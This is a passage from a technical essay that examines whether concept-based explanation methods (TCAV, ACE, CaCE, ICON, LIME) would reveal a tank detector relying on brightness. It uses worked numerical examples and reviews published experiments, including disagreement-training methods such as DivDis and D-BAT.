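for all 50 photographs. Every sensitivity is positive, so "tank hull" gets a TCAV score of 1.0, the maximum, from a model that ignores tanks completely. The whole score comes from the brightness that the hull pieces happen to have. The significance test won't catch the mistake either, because each new batch of dark counterexamples will again give a score of about 1.0.

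If the counterexamples are instead images that are as bright as the hull but contain no tank, their average is (0.8, 0.1). The difference is then (0, 0.8), the CAV is (0, 1), and the sensitivity is 0. This is correct, because the model doesn't rely on tank shape. The next table varies only the brightness of the counterexamples.

| Brightness of the counterexamples | CAV | Sensitivity | TCAV score for "tank hull" |
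|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | (0.35, 0.94) | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | (0.06, 1.00) | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | (−0.12, 0.99) | −0.25 | 0 |

The sensitivity shrinks gradually as the counterexamples get closer to the hull in brightness. The TCAV score counts only signs, so it stays at 1.0 until the brightness matches and then drops to 0. With real images, the score in the fourth row would not always be 0. Some random batches would be slightly darker than the hull and others slightly brighter, so the scores would alternate between 1.0 and 0 and average about 0.5, and the significance test would correctly reject the concept.

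ACE's usual counterexamples would not be matched in this way. According to the code's instructions, they are random images from "the dataset", which for this detector could mean ImageNet or the 100 training photographs. ImageNet images vary in brightness, and their average is probably lower than that of a sunlit hull, as in the second row. Half the training photographs show tanks in sunshine and half show dark forest. If the tank photographs average the same as the hull pieces, the counterexamples from this set average (0.5, 0.5), and the difference from the hull is (0.3, 0.4), which points in the same direction as (0.6, 0.8). Adding tank photographs to the counterexamples shortens the difference without changing its direction, so the score is still 1.0.

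### Scoring everything else

An engineer would see the whole list of concepts, not just the hull. The following table compares two detectors on the dark counterexamples from earlier, one whose score is 2 × brightness and one whose score is 2 × tank shape.

| Cluster | Average activation | CAV | Sensitivity, brightness detector | Sensitivity, tank-shape detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | (0.8, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
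| Sunlit leaves | (0.7, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |
| Sky | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |

The hull scores 1.0 for both detectors, so its score is no evidence about which feature the detector uses. The leaves are more informative because they score 1.0 for the brightness detector, but would score around 0.5 for the tank-shape detector and fail the significance test. For the brightness detector, ACE would list hull, leaves and sky as tied for first place, which should concern anyone who expected a tank detector.

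An engineer still couldn't tell from ACE's report what was wrong. They could reasonably conclude that the network uses foliage and sky as context, much as Ghorbani and colleagues concluded about basketball jerseys. The example is also easier for ACE than a real network would be. Here leaves differ from the counterexamples only in brightness, while in a real layer they would also differ in texture, colour, padding and much else, so even a good detector might give them a score other than 0.5.

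The sizes of the sensitivities are a further clue, because the brightness detector responds more strongly to leaves and sky than to the hull. The TCAV score discards these sizes.

Another check is to compare the CAVs. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that the CAVs of different concepts can be entangled, and recommends checking whether related concepts depend on each other as expected. In this example, the CAVs for hull and leaves have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which is suspiciously high for two things that share little except sunlight. In practice, the padding and the blur from enlargement would also make all of ACE's CAVs more similar, so a high similarity wouldn't point to brightness in particular.

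### If a classifier sets the direction

The calculation so far takes the CAV to be the difference between two averages. Bianchi and colleagues do compute it that way, but standard TCAV fits a linear classifier, which also takes account of how the activations scatter around their averages. Schmalwasser and colleagues connect the two approaches through Fisher's discriminant, a classic linear classifier whose direction is proportional to

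Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations of the examples and the counterexamples. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each neuron varies within the two groups and which neurons vary together. If all neurons vary equally and independently, Σ has no effect on the direction, which is then the difference between the averages. TCAV uses a linear support vector machine, which gives the same direction as Fisher's discriminant fitted only to the support vectors, the images that determine where the boundary lies.

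The next table applies the formula to the hull and the dark counterexamples, for the brightness detector.

| Scatter within each group | CAV | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and shape vary equally and independently | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| Brightness varies twice as much as shape (standard deviations 0.2 and 0.1) | (0.18, 0.98) | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.6 between brightness and shape | (−0.14, 0.99) | −0.29 | 0 |

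In the second row, brightness is a noisier guide than shape to whether a piece is hull, so the classifier gives it less weight. This reduces the error, but not enough to change the score. In the last row, brighter pieces also tend to show more of the tank shape within each group. The classifier can then separate the groups better by subtracting some brightness, which flips the sign of the sensitivity. A score of 0 would suggest that the hull counts against the answer "tank", which is just as wrong as a score of 1.0. The correct sensitivity of 0 would need a correlation of exactly 0.375, so a fitted classifier could reach it only by chance.

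Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference between averages because fitted classifiers pick up "distractors", meaning signals unrelated to the concept. In one of their simulations, a model with weights (1, −1) ignores a concept that lies in the direction (1, 1), so the model's sensitivity to that concept should be 0. When they added a distractor at different angles, the sensitivity calculated from the difference between averages was always 0, while the sensitivity calculated from the fitted classifier changed with the angle.

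The difference between averages works in the simulation but goes wrong in the tank example because the distractors differ. In the simulation, the distractor is random noise that affects examples and counterexamples alike, so averaging removes it. In the tank photographs, the examples are bright and the counterexamples are dark, so averaging over more of them only measures that gap more precisely. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research.

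### Adding and removing the hull

Ghorbani and colleagues ran a test in which they added and removed pieces of images. The test doesn't depend on a CAV, so it seems like it could settle the matter.

Suppose the detector outputs "tank" when an image's average brightness is above 0.5, and a photograph has a brightness of 0.8 throughout, with the hull covering 20% of its area. Placing the hull alone on a blank, mid-grey image with a brightness of 0.46 gives an average of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.53, so the detector outputs "tank". Any patch as bright as the hull, including a patch of leaves, would have the same effect if it covered at least 12% of the image, but an engineer would naturally conclude from the hull result that the detector recognises the hull.

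Removing the hull from the original photograph, by contrast, lowers the average brightness to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.73, so the tank score drops from 1.6 to about 1.5 and the answer is still "tank". The engineer would have to grey out almost 90% of the picture to change the answer.

Greying out an area of leaves lowers the score exactly as much as greying out an equal area of hull, so comparing pieces of equal size would show an engineer that the detector doesn't treat the hull differently from the leaves. The comparison wouldn't identify brightness as the property the pieces share. As with the lionfish's spines, a piece of hull carries its shape and its bright pixels together. Separating them would require a picture of a dark hull, which nobody can make by adding and removing pieces of bright photographs.

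### When the shortcut is a patch

ACE is much better at revealing a shortcut that is a separate object or patch. Sauter and colleagues drew a small red square in the upper left corner of every image that contained tumour tissue, and trained a network to distinguish these images from images of healthy tissue. The network classified every test image correctly. ACE returned four significant concepts for the tumour class, all with a score of 1.0. One of them consisted entirely of red squares, which a pathologist would recognise as unrelated to biology.

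The equivalent for tanks would be a fence, a date stamp or a muddy track that appeared only in the tank photographs. ACE would probably cluster the image pieces that showed it, and an engineer could recognise the problem at a glance without having thought of it beforehand.

Lighting can form a patch too, as with the leaf shadows that Amara and colleagues found in their plant photographs. They suggest that the network may confuse these shadows with the dark spots of black rot. However, shadows also scored high for healthy blueberry and tomato leaves, which have no such spots. The high scores alone fit two explanations equally well. The network may use shadows, in different ways for different plants. Or the shadow pieces may score high because they differ from the random counterexamples in some more general way, such as their darkness or plain background.

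In the experiment closest to the tank problem, Sauter and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault that affected the whole image. They trained a network to tell melanoma from other skin cancers, taking all the melanoma images from one collection and all the others from another. The collections came from different scanners and staining procedures and differed visibly in brightness and colour. The network scored 100% on the test images, while a similar network, trained after the researchers had evened out the colours, had scored 94.3%.

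ACE returned one significant concept for the first network, with a score of 1.0. Sauter and colleagues admit that it was hard to recognise by eye. The pieces had no cell shape or texture in common, and the researchers discovered that they all came from the same collection only after printing a list of their sources. They count this as a success for ACE.

That is too generous, because every melanoma image came from one collection, so a concept that truly captured melanoma would have produced the same list. The lack of a common cell shape is better evidence, but the people who judged it already knew about the fault because they had planted it. The tank engineers would not have known about theirs. They could trace every piece of hull back to a bright photograph, but they would find the same thing if their detector worked perfectly.

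## Does a high concept score show that the model uses the concept?

In the two-neuron example, TCAV gave "tank hull" the highest possible score even though the detector ignores tanks. The activations were made up, so the example shows that this mistake is possible, but not that it happens in practice. Several research groups have looked for it in trained networks, often using images they built so that they could change one concept and see how the output responded.

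### Changing one concept and nothing else

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, describe an imaginary bicycle classifier. Bicycles and cars usually appear together in its training photographs, but it has learned to recognise bicycles without using the cars, so editing the cars out hardly changes the bicycle score. A correlation-based explanation method may still give "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle".

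Their alternative is the causal concept effect, or CaCE:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for an image I, E is an average over images, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The do-operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, stands for an intervention. The intervention do(C = 1) adds the concept to every image, whatever else the image shows, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The intervention do(C = 0) removes the concept from every image.

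The conditional difference looks almost the same:

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

Calculating the difference in the model's average output between images with the concept and images without it requires only existing images and no intervention.

Suppose the tank detector outputs 1 for a bright picture and 0 for a dark one. The two measures then give these results for the 100 training photographs.

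| Concept | Conditional difference | CaCE |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 |
| Tank | 1 | 0 |

The conditional difference is 1 for "tank" because every photograph with a tank is bright and every photograph without one is dark. CaCE is 0 because a bright photograph stays bright after someone paints out the tank. But filling in the last column requires dark pictures of tanks and bright pictures of empty forest, which the researchers in the story didn't have.

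CaCE suits the tank problem in one respect, because a concept doesn't have to be part of the image. For example, Goyal and colleagues list "brightness above some threshold" as a concept. But CaCE's definition assumes that one can change a concept without changing any other, which is false if two concepts are mutually exclusive.

The result also depends on how one makes the change. Darkening a sunny photograph in an image editor leaves its sharp shadows in place, while photographing the same tank on a cloudy day removes them. A network that has learned to recognise shadows might react only to the second change.

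### Bars, bathrooms and blonde hair

Goyal and colleagues compared CaCE with TCAV on several datasets. In the simplest, BARS, each picture shows a single bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. The researchers could recolour any bar exactly, so they could measure the true effect of colour on each network they trained.

COCO-Miniplaces was made by pasting an object cut from another photograph, such as a dog, onto pictures of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. These two classes were chosen because networks easily confuse them. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks ignored the object.

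CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The networks classified the faces as male or female, and the concept was blonde hair. Nobody can recolour the hair in an existing photograph perfectly, so the "true" effect for CelebA is an estimate based on photographs recoloured by StarGAN, a network that edits faces.

The table gives the share of each class that had the concept in training. The first class is horizontal bars, bathrooms or women.

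| Concept | Share with the concept, first class / second class | Effect of changing the concept | Conditional difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
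| Pasted object | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.049 (estimate) | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| Blonde hair | 99% / 50% | 0.176 (estimate) | 0.376 | 0.953 |
| Blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.523 (estimate) | 0.752 | 1.000 |

In the first row, recolouring the bars did not change the network's output, yet colour got a TCAV score of 0.76. The conditional difference of 0.21 is also misleading. With this split, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a network that recognised orientation perfectly and ignored colour would still have a conditional difference of 0.20.

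### Estimating the effect with a generative model

Researchers usually can't change a concept exactly in an ordinary photograph, so Goyal and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder. This network's encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code, the class label and a label for the concept.

One way to estimate CaCE is to draw a random code and have the decoder produce two images from it, with the same class label but with the concept label on in one and off in the other. The classifier runs on both images, and the difference between its outputs is averaged over many codes. A second version starts from a real photograph, encodes it, decodes it with the concept label flipped, and compares the classifier's outputs for the new image and the original.

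The first version came close to the true effects. It gave 0.59 for the bars at 99/1, where the true effect was 0.58, and 0.651 for the pasted object at 99/1, where the true effect was 0.694. The second version was less reliable, giving about half the true effect in both cases and only 0.04 for the bars at 99/50, where the true effect was 0.39.

The weakness of both versions is that the autoencoder learns from the same kind of photographs as the classifier. If bicycles usually come with cars, the decoder may add a car whenever it receives the label "bicycle", and the measured effect of bicycles will then include that of cars. Goyal and colleagues expect their method to reduce this confounding but probably not remove it.

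They propose two checks, which they ran on images of coloured digits. When the concept is the class label, the effect should be large, and they measured 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. When the concept is a random label, the effect should be near zero, and they measured 0.003. An autoencoder that fails either check is probably unreliable, but one that passes both may still give wrong estimates.

Even in their most lopsided training sets, 1% of the images were mismatched, but none of the tank photographs are. The class label and the brightness label would be identical for all 100 photographs, so the decoder could not learn which label should control the tank and which should control the light.

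### Is the comparison with TCAV fair?

CaCE and TCAV are on different scales. CaCE is the average size of a change in the output, with a neutral value of 0. A TCAV score is the share of images with a positive derivative, with a neutral value of 0.5. If the pasted object raises the bathroom score a little in every photograph, the correct TCAV score is 1.000, even though the effect is only 0.694. Kim and colleagues never presented their score as the size of an effect, so the difference between the two columns of the table doesn't measure TCAV's error.

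The two methods also measure changes in different outputs. TCAV usually differentiates the logit, while CaCE here compares final outputs between 0 and 1. If recolouring a bar raises a network's logit for "horizontal" from 9 to 10, the probability rises from 0.99988 to 0.99995. The CaCE score would round to 0.00, but the derivative would be clearly positive. So the 0.76 in the first row could reflect a real response to colour that was too weak to change any answer. Goyal and colleagues don't say whether that score passed the significance test that Kim and colleagues require.

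TCAV puts the networks in nearly the right order, but a score that followed only the correlation in the data would produce a similar order. This is because a stronger correlation generally came with a stronger reliance on the concept in these experiments. In the table, the TCAV score never falls as the true effect of a concept rises, and neither does the conditional difference, which measures the dataset as much as the network.

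In another pair of BARS experiments, Goyal and colleagues trained one network on balanced colours and another on a 90/10 split, with enough images that both learned to ignore colour. The true effect of colour was zero for both networks, but colour's TCAV score was 0 for the first and 1.0 for the second.

The objection about scales doesn't undermine this result, because no conversion between the scales can reconcile 0 with 1.0. The 90/10 network even scored slightly higher than the 99/50 network in the table, which did rely on colour and scored 0.96. A very weak response in the logit could still explain the 1.0, but an engineer couldn't tell it from a strong one. *α-TCAV* points out that the score of 0 is ambiguous too, since zero and negative derivatives both produce it. It can mean either that the concept has no influence or that it counts against the class.

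In Kim and colleagues' own caption experiment, TCAV scores closely tracked how much the networks relied on the captions. However, the captions occupied a separate strip of each image, whereas a bar's colour and orientation share the same pixels.

### CAVs that represent two concepts at once

The hull got its high score because its CAV also pointed towards brightness. In *Explaining Explainability*, Angus Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. By their definition, the CAV for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if

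a⁺ · v > a⁻ · v

for every pair of activations a⁺ and a⁻, where v is the CAV for "red", a⁺ comes from an image with a triangle and a⁻ from an image without one. In other words, the CAV for "red" also sorts images by whether they contain triangles.

They tested this on Elements, a synthetic dataset whose images each contain several drawn objects. They trained one network on each of three versions of the dataset and measured the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle".

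| Training images | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| Every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally common | no positive association |
| Only triangles are red, but triangles also come in other colours | slightly positive |
| Red and triangles always occur together | nearly as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

The last version is the tank table with different features. CAVs fitted for "tank" and "bright" on such a network would point in nearly the same direction and so get nearly the same score. A high similarity between two CAVs is a warning that their scores aren't independent, but it doesn't show which concept the network uses.

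CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity. The CAV for "red" therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green".

Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". With the first version of the data, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high in several layers. With the second version, "red" also scored high, which they consider misleading because the class doesn't depend on colour. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of them correctly, so they think the network is unlikely to have used red.

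Perfect accuracy on triangles of every colour shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle, but it could still use red as extra evidence. Every red object in this version of the data is a triangle, so using red this way would never cause a mistake. Ruling it out would require testing the network on a red striped square, or recolouring the triangles and measuring the change in its output, as Goyal and colleagues did with the bars. Without such a test, the high score for red could come from an entangled CAV, from reliance on red, or from both.

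### Different layers, different answers

A CAV belongs to one layer, and a concept's score can change from one layer to the next. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, even though the CAVs in every layer recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy. In a network trained on ImageNet, "striped" raised the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

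Nicolson and colleagues measured how common this is with the formula

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above that of random CAVs. The value is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, so most layers usually agreed. But in 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ImageNet cases, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. *E-TCAV* (2026) likewise reports that layers can disagree about a concept and that TCAV scores can be statistically insignificant. The original ACE experiments used a single layer, so they couldn't reveal such disagreements.

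Agreement between layers isn't enough to show that a model uses a concept either, as Nicolson and colleagues found with a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They fitted CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. These CAVs distinguished images with the feature from random images with only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Yet many of the TCAV scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant images, as an expert would expect.

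They then replaced the random counterexamples with images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, but CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were now often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because they shared counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, although the TCAV results alone would have given a reader little reason to doubt them.

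### The choice of images for the test

The images used to fit a CAV are often called a probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which classifies scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields.

They first used a simple method that predicts the network's answers from the concepts labelled in each image. For "hockey arena", the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They also tried a method that names individual neurons, and 60 of the 123 neurons they examined got very different names with the two datasets. For example, one neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

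For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted CAVs for 32 concepts on each of two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The CAVs detected their concepts well, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, so they were almost perpendicular. For "rock" the similarity was slightly negative. The researchers suspect that this is because the datasets differ in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

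Some of this difference may be noise, because Schmalwasser's group found that changing only the random images can greatly change a CAV's direction. Two very different CAVs can also produce the same TCAV score, and Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions without reporting scores. Still, a CAV named "rock" clearly depends on the particular photographs of rocks used to train it. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) adds that a TCAV score may depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of counterexamples, and describes an attack meant to push the score towards 0 or 1.

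Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This is generally sensible because it avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images, but it would backfire with the tank detector. A probe dataset that resembled the detector's training photographs would also have tanks only in bright images, as ACE's own examples do.

They also question whether networks could be using some of the listed concepts. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but each was harder for a simple classifier to recognise than the bathroom itself. A network seems unlikely to learn these harder concepts first and then use them to recognise a bathroom.

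### Scores for things the network never saw

Recent work tries to make TCAV less noisy. *α-TCAV* proposes replacing each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, so that an image whose derivative is close to zero counts as about one half instead of flipping between 0 and 1. With the right setting, each image's vote becomes the probability that its derivative is positive, given the uncertainty in the CAV. Averaging the scores of several runs also helps. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* shows that the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

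Both remedies deal with chance variation between samples, not with a consistent bias such as the hull's dark counterexamples.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of systematic error. The researchers trained a network on skin photographs after removing every image with a visible microscope lens, so the network couldn't have learned to use a lens as a shortcut. They then pasted a lens into between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images in the test set. A good method should give the lens almost no importance.

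To compare methods, the researchers converted each TCAV score to its distance from 0.5 and calculated each concept's share of the total for 18 concepts and classes. An equal split would give each 5.6%. The lens's share stayed high for two versions of TCAV, one with fitted classifiers and one with differences between averages. In a similar test, the researchers pasted a timestamp into images that already had a lens, and used a network that had learned to rely on the lens but had never seen a timestamp. The timestamp's share was about 9% with differences between averages. With fitted classifiers, it varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets.

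This is strong evidence that correlations in the test images can produce high scores, but Rane and colleagues partly assumed that the correct answer was zero. They inferred it from the training data instead of measuring how the output changed when they pasted in the lens, and a network may still react to an object it has never seen.

Their simulation partly fills this gap. They generated drawings from known variables and provided 100 candidate concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the drawings, so no network could rely on them. They tested linear probes, which rate a concept by how well a simple classifier can read it from the activations. The probes rated irrelevant concepts 8 to 12 times as important when their correlation with a relevant concept was 0.6 as when it was zero.

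Their own method, ICON, considers all the labelled concepts and the class label together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations into a share for each of them and an unexplained share, which together add up to 1. When two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one with the stronger link. In both skin tests, it assigned less than 1% to the artefact the network had never seen. In the simulation, the importance of irrelevant concepts hardly grew as the correlation increased.

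Another network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed its final layer mainly to the person's sex. Retraining the network on a sample in which sex no longer predicted drinking lowered its accuracy to 53.3%. The retraining is better evidence than the ICON score that the network used sex, because it removed the correlation between sex and drinking.

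ICON would not solve the tank problem. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that no calculation can uniquely divide the variation two concepts share, and that giving it to the concept with the stronger link is a convention. In the 100 tank photographs, "bright" and "tank" have identical labels, so neither concept has a stronger link to anything than the other.

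## What happened when researchers rebuilt the tank test?

Rane and colleagues knew what their skin networks should ignore because they had chosen the training images. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin took a similar approach in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), where they deliberately trained a classifier to use a shortcut and tested whether people would notice.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The researchers used only 20 training photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a linear classifier on the activations from an early layer of a pretrained Inception network. An early layer mostly detects colours and edges, so the classifier was unlikely to learn what a wolf looks like. On 60 more photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position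 or pose.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier labelled eight correctly, but it labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME and answered the questions again.

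LIME is a feature attribution method. It hides random combinations of superpixels, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the superpixels still visible. The superpixels with the largest weights in the formula become the explanation.

| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

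The explanations seem to have helped a lot, but the students had an easier task than the researchers in the tank story. Their ten photographs included two that could reveal the classifier's reliance on snow, both misclassified, and nearly half the students mentioned snow before seeing any explanation. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without LIME, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

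The experiment also doesn't establish which property of the snow mattered. *Why Should I Trust You?* counts "snow, background, or equivalent" as a correct answer. The classifier also responded to light backgrounds, so it may have relied on lightness rather than snow, and LIME would highlight the same superpixels in both cases. The distinction didn't matter for the students, because relying on either is a good reason to distrust a wolf detector.

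### A heat map of a real tank

The tank heat map that Gwern mentions comes from *Picasso* (Henderson and Rothe, 2017), a paper about a free tool for visualising what image classifiers respond to. Henderson and Rothe retell the tank story and ask whether their tool could have helped the Army. However, they used VGG16, a standard pretrained classifier already good at recognising tanks, rather than training a faulty detector. The photograph they used shows Renault tanks from the First World War.

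VGG16 gave the label "tank" a probability of 94%. Picasso then covered one part of the photograph at a time and recorded the new probability to produce an occlusion map. Gwern notes that the probability depended on the treads, not the sky. Picasso's saliency map, a heat map of derivatives, was also brightest on the tank.

Henderson, in *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks with Open-source Picasso*, adds that covering some of the tread made "half-track" more likely. This is a sensible mistake, because a half-track has ordinary wheels at the front and tracks at the back. In a photograph of a half-track, covering the wheels made "tank" more likely. A network that had learned only the weather would probably not confuse the two vehicles in this way.

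The maps therefore showed that a good classifier was using the right part of the picture. They didn't test whether Picasso would expose a bad one, but we can estimate what it would show for the brightness detector from earlier. Suppose the tool covers 5% of the picture at a time with mid-grey of brightness 0.46. Covering sky with a brightness of 0.9 lowers the picture's average brightness by 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.46) = 0.022. Covering a sunlit hull of 0.8 lowers it by 0.017, and covering a shadow of 0.2 raises it by 0.013.

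Picasso darkens a region if covering it lowers the probability, so its map would look like a faint negative of the photograph. The sky would appear to matter most, which should alarm an engineer. This map is more helpful than the flat saliency map the same detector would give, though the engineer might still conclude that the detector relies on the sky rather than on brightness.

### Aligned AI's tanks

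Leask, Armstrong and Gorman built the faulty detector in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, as in the Dreyfus version of the story. They then fine-tuned CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, to separate the two groups.

Their post for Aligned AI shows the results as sets of 30 images, sorted by how confident the classifier was that each contained a tank. The classifier separated the training images perfectly. They then ran it on similar unlabelled images in which brightness and tanks were less strongly correlated, and displayed a random 30 of these. Most of the images on the "tank" side now had no tank in them.

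This is some evidence against Gwern's view that a modern detector would probably avoid the mistake, since CLIP is the kind of pretrained network Gwern had in mind. However, Leask and colleagues inferred the reliance on brightness from the sorted images. They don't report darkening a picture of a tank to see whether the classification changed, so the classifier may have used something else that goes with sunshine, such as blue sky or sharp shadows.

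Their method then produced another classifier that fit the same training labels but relied on tankiness. To show how the two classifiers differed, they picked the unlabelled images on which the classifiers' outputs conflicted most. They thought two images were enough, one that only the old classifier labelled "tank" and one that only the new classifier did. If the old classifier had learned brightness and the new one tankiness, these would be a bright forest and a dark tank.

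This is a promising way to explain a classifier's reliance on brightness. An engineer sees whole photographs, so the lighting is visible, whereas ACE would show fragments of sunlit tanks. The same two images also make it obvious which classifier to keep.

But the post is only a demonstration. It gives no error rates, doesn't say how many images there were, and doesn't describe the algorithm. Leask and colleagues say the new classifier sorted the unlabelled images correctly, and they show 30 of them. Even if those 30 were a random sample and all sorted correctly, the true error rate could still be almost 10% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

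One reader asked for technical details and said that without them they didn't know what to take from the post. They were told that a paper was forthcoming. That paper is probably *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which lists Gorman as another author. It describes the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation in full and reports results on six datasets, none of which contains tanks. The tank experiment's error rates apparently haven't been published, and the published algorithm may differ from the one used for the post.

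### Training classifiers to disagree

Two other groups published the same basic idea in 2022. They trained several classifiers to agree on the labelled images and disagree on unlabelled ones, then used a few new labels to choose between them.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version DivDis. It uses one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Training minimises

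Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head number i. L is the usual penalty for getting labelled images wrong. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's. R is a penalty for giving an unexpected proportion of each answer, and the numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms.

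Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 for each combination of bright or dark and tank or no tank. The mutual information of two heads would be as follows.

| What the heads do on the unlabelled photographs | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Both follow brightness | 1 bit |
| One follows brightness and the other always gives the opposite answer | 1 bit |
| One follows brightness and the other follows tankiness | 0 bits |

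The middle row shows why DivDis doesn't simply reward disagreement. Two heads that always contradict each other are still using the same feature. A head that answered "tank" for every unlabelled photograph would also have zero mutual information with any other head, and R is meant to prevent this.

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the top few. Lee and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert shows whether a head has learned the animal or the background. For the tank detector, one labelled picture of a dark tank would do the same.

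The researchers tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds without the 240 mismatched training images, so the background predicted the bird perfectly. The unlabelled images still included mismatches, and the researchers had 16 new labels for choosing one of DivDis's heads. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis got 82.4% right, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained in the ordinary way. Using labels to choose between two ordinary networks gave only 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ.

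Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing between the heads without new labels, by comparing their heat maps. They demonstrate this on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, where one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. This wouldn't work as well for telling darkness from tankiness, because a head using either one could produce a map that highlights the hull.

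The other method, D-BAT, comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. It trains one model normally, then trains another with an extra penalty on each unlabelled image:

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

For the tank detector, p₁ and p₂ would be the probabilities that the original and new models assign to "tank". Suppose the original model gives a dark tank a probability of 0.1. If the new model also gives it 0.1, the penalty is −log 0.18, or about 1.71. If the new model gives it 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.20.

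In one experiment, each digit from 0 to 9 had its own colour during training, but the colours were random in the test. A model trained the ordinary way got 12.3% of the test digits right, close to guessing, while one trained with D-BAT got 90.2%.

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a poor choice of unlabelled images can create a new shortcut. If the unlabelled tank photographs came from a different camera, the new model could classify the original camera's pictures by brightness and reverse that rule for the other camera's. It would fit the labels and disagree with the original model without learning anything about tanks.

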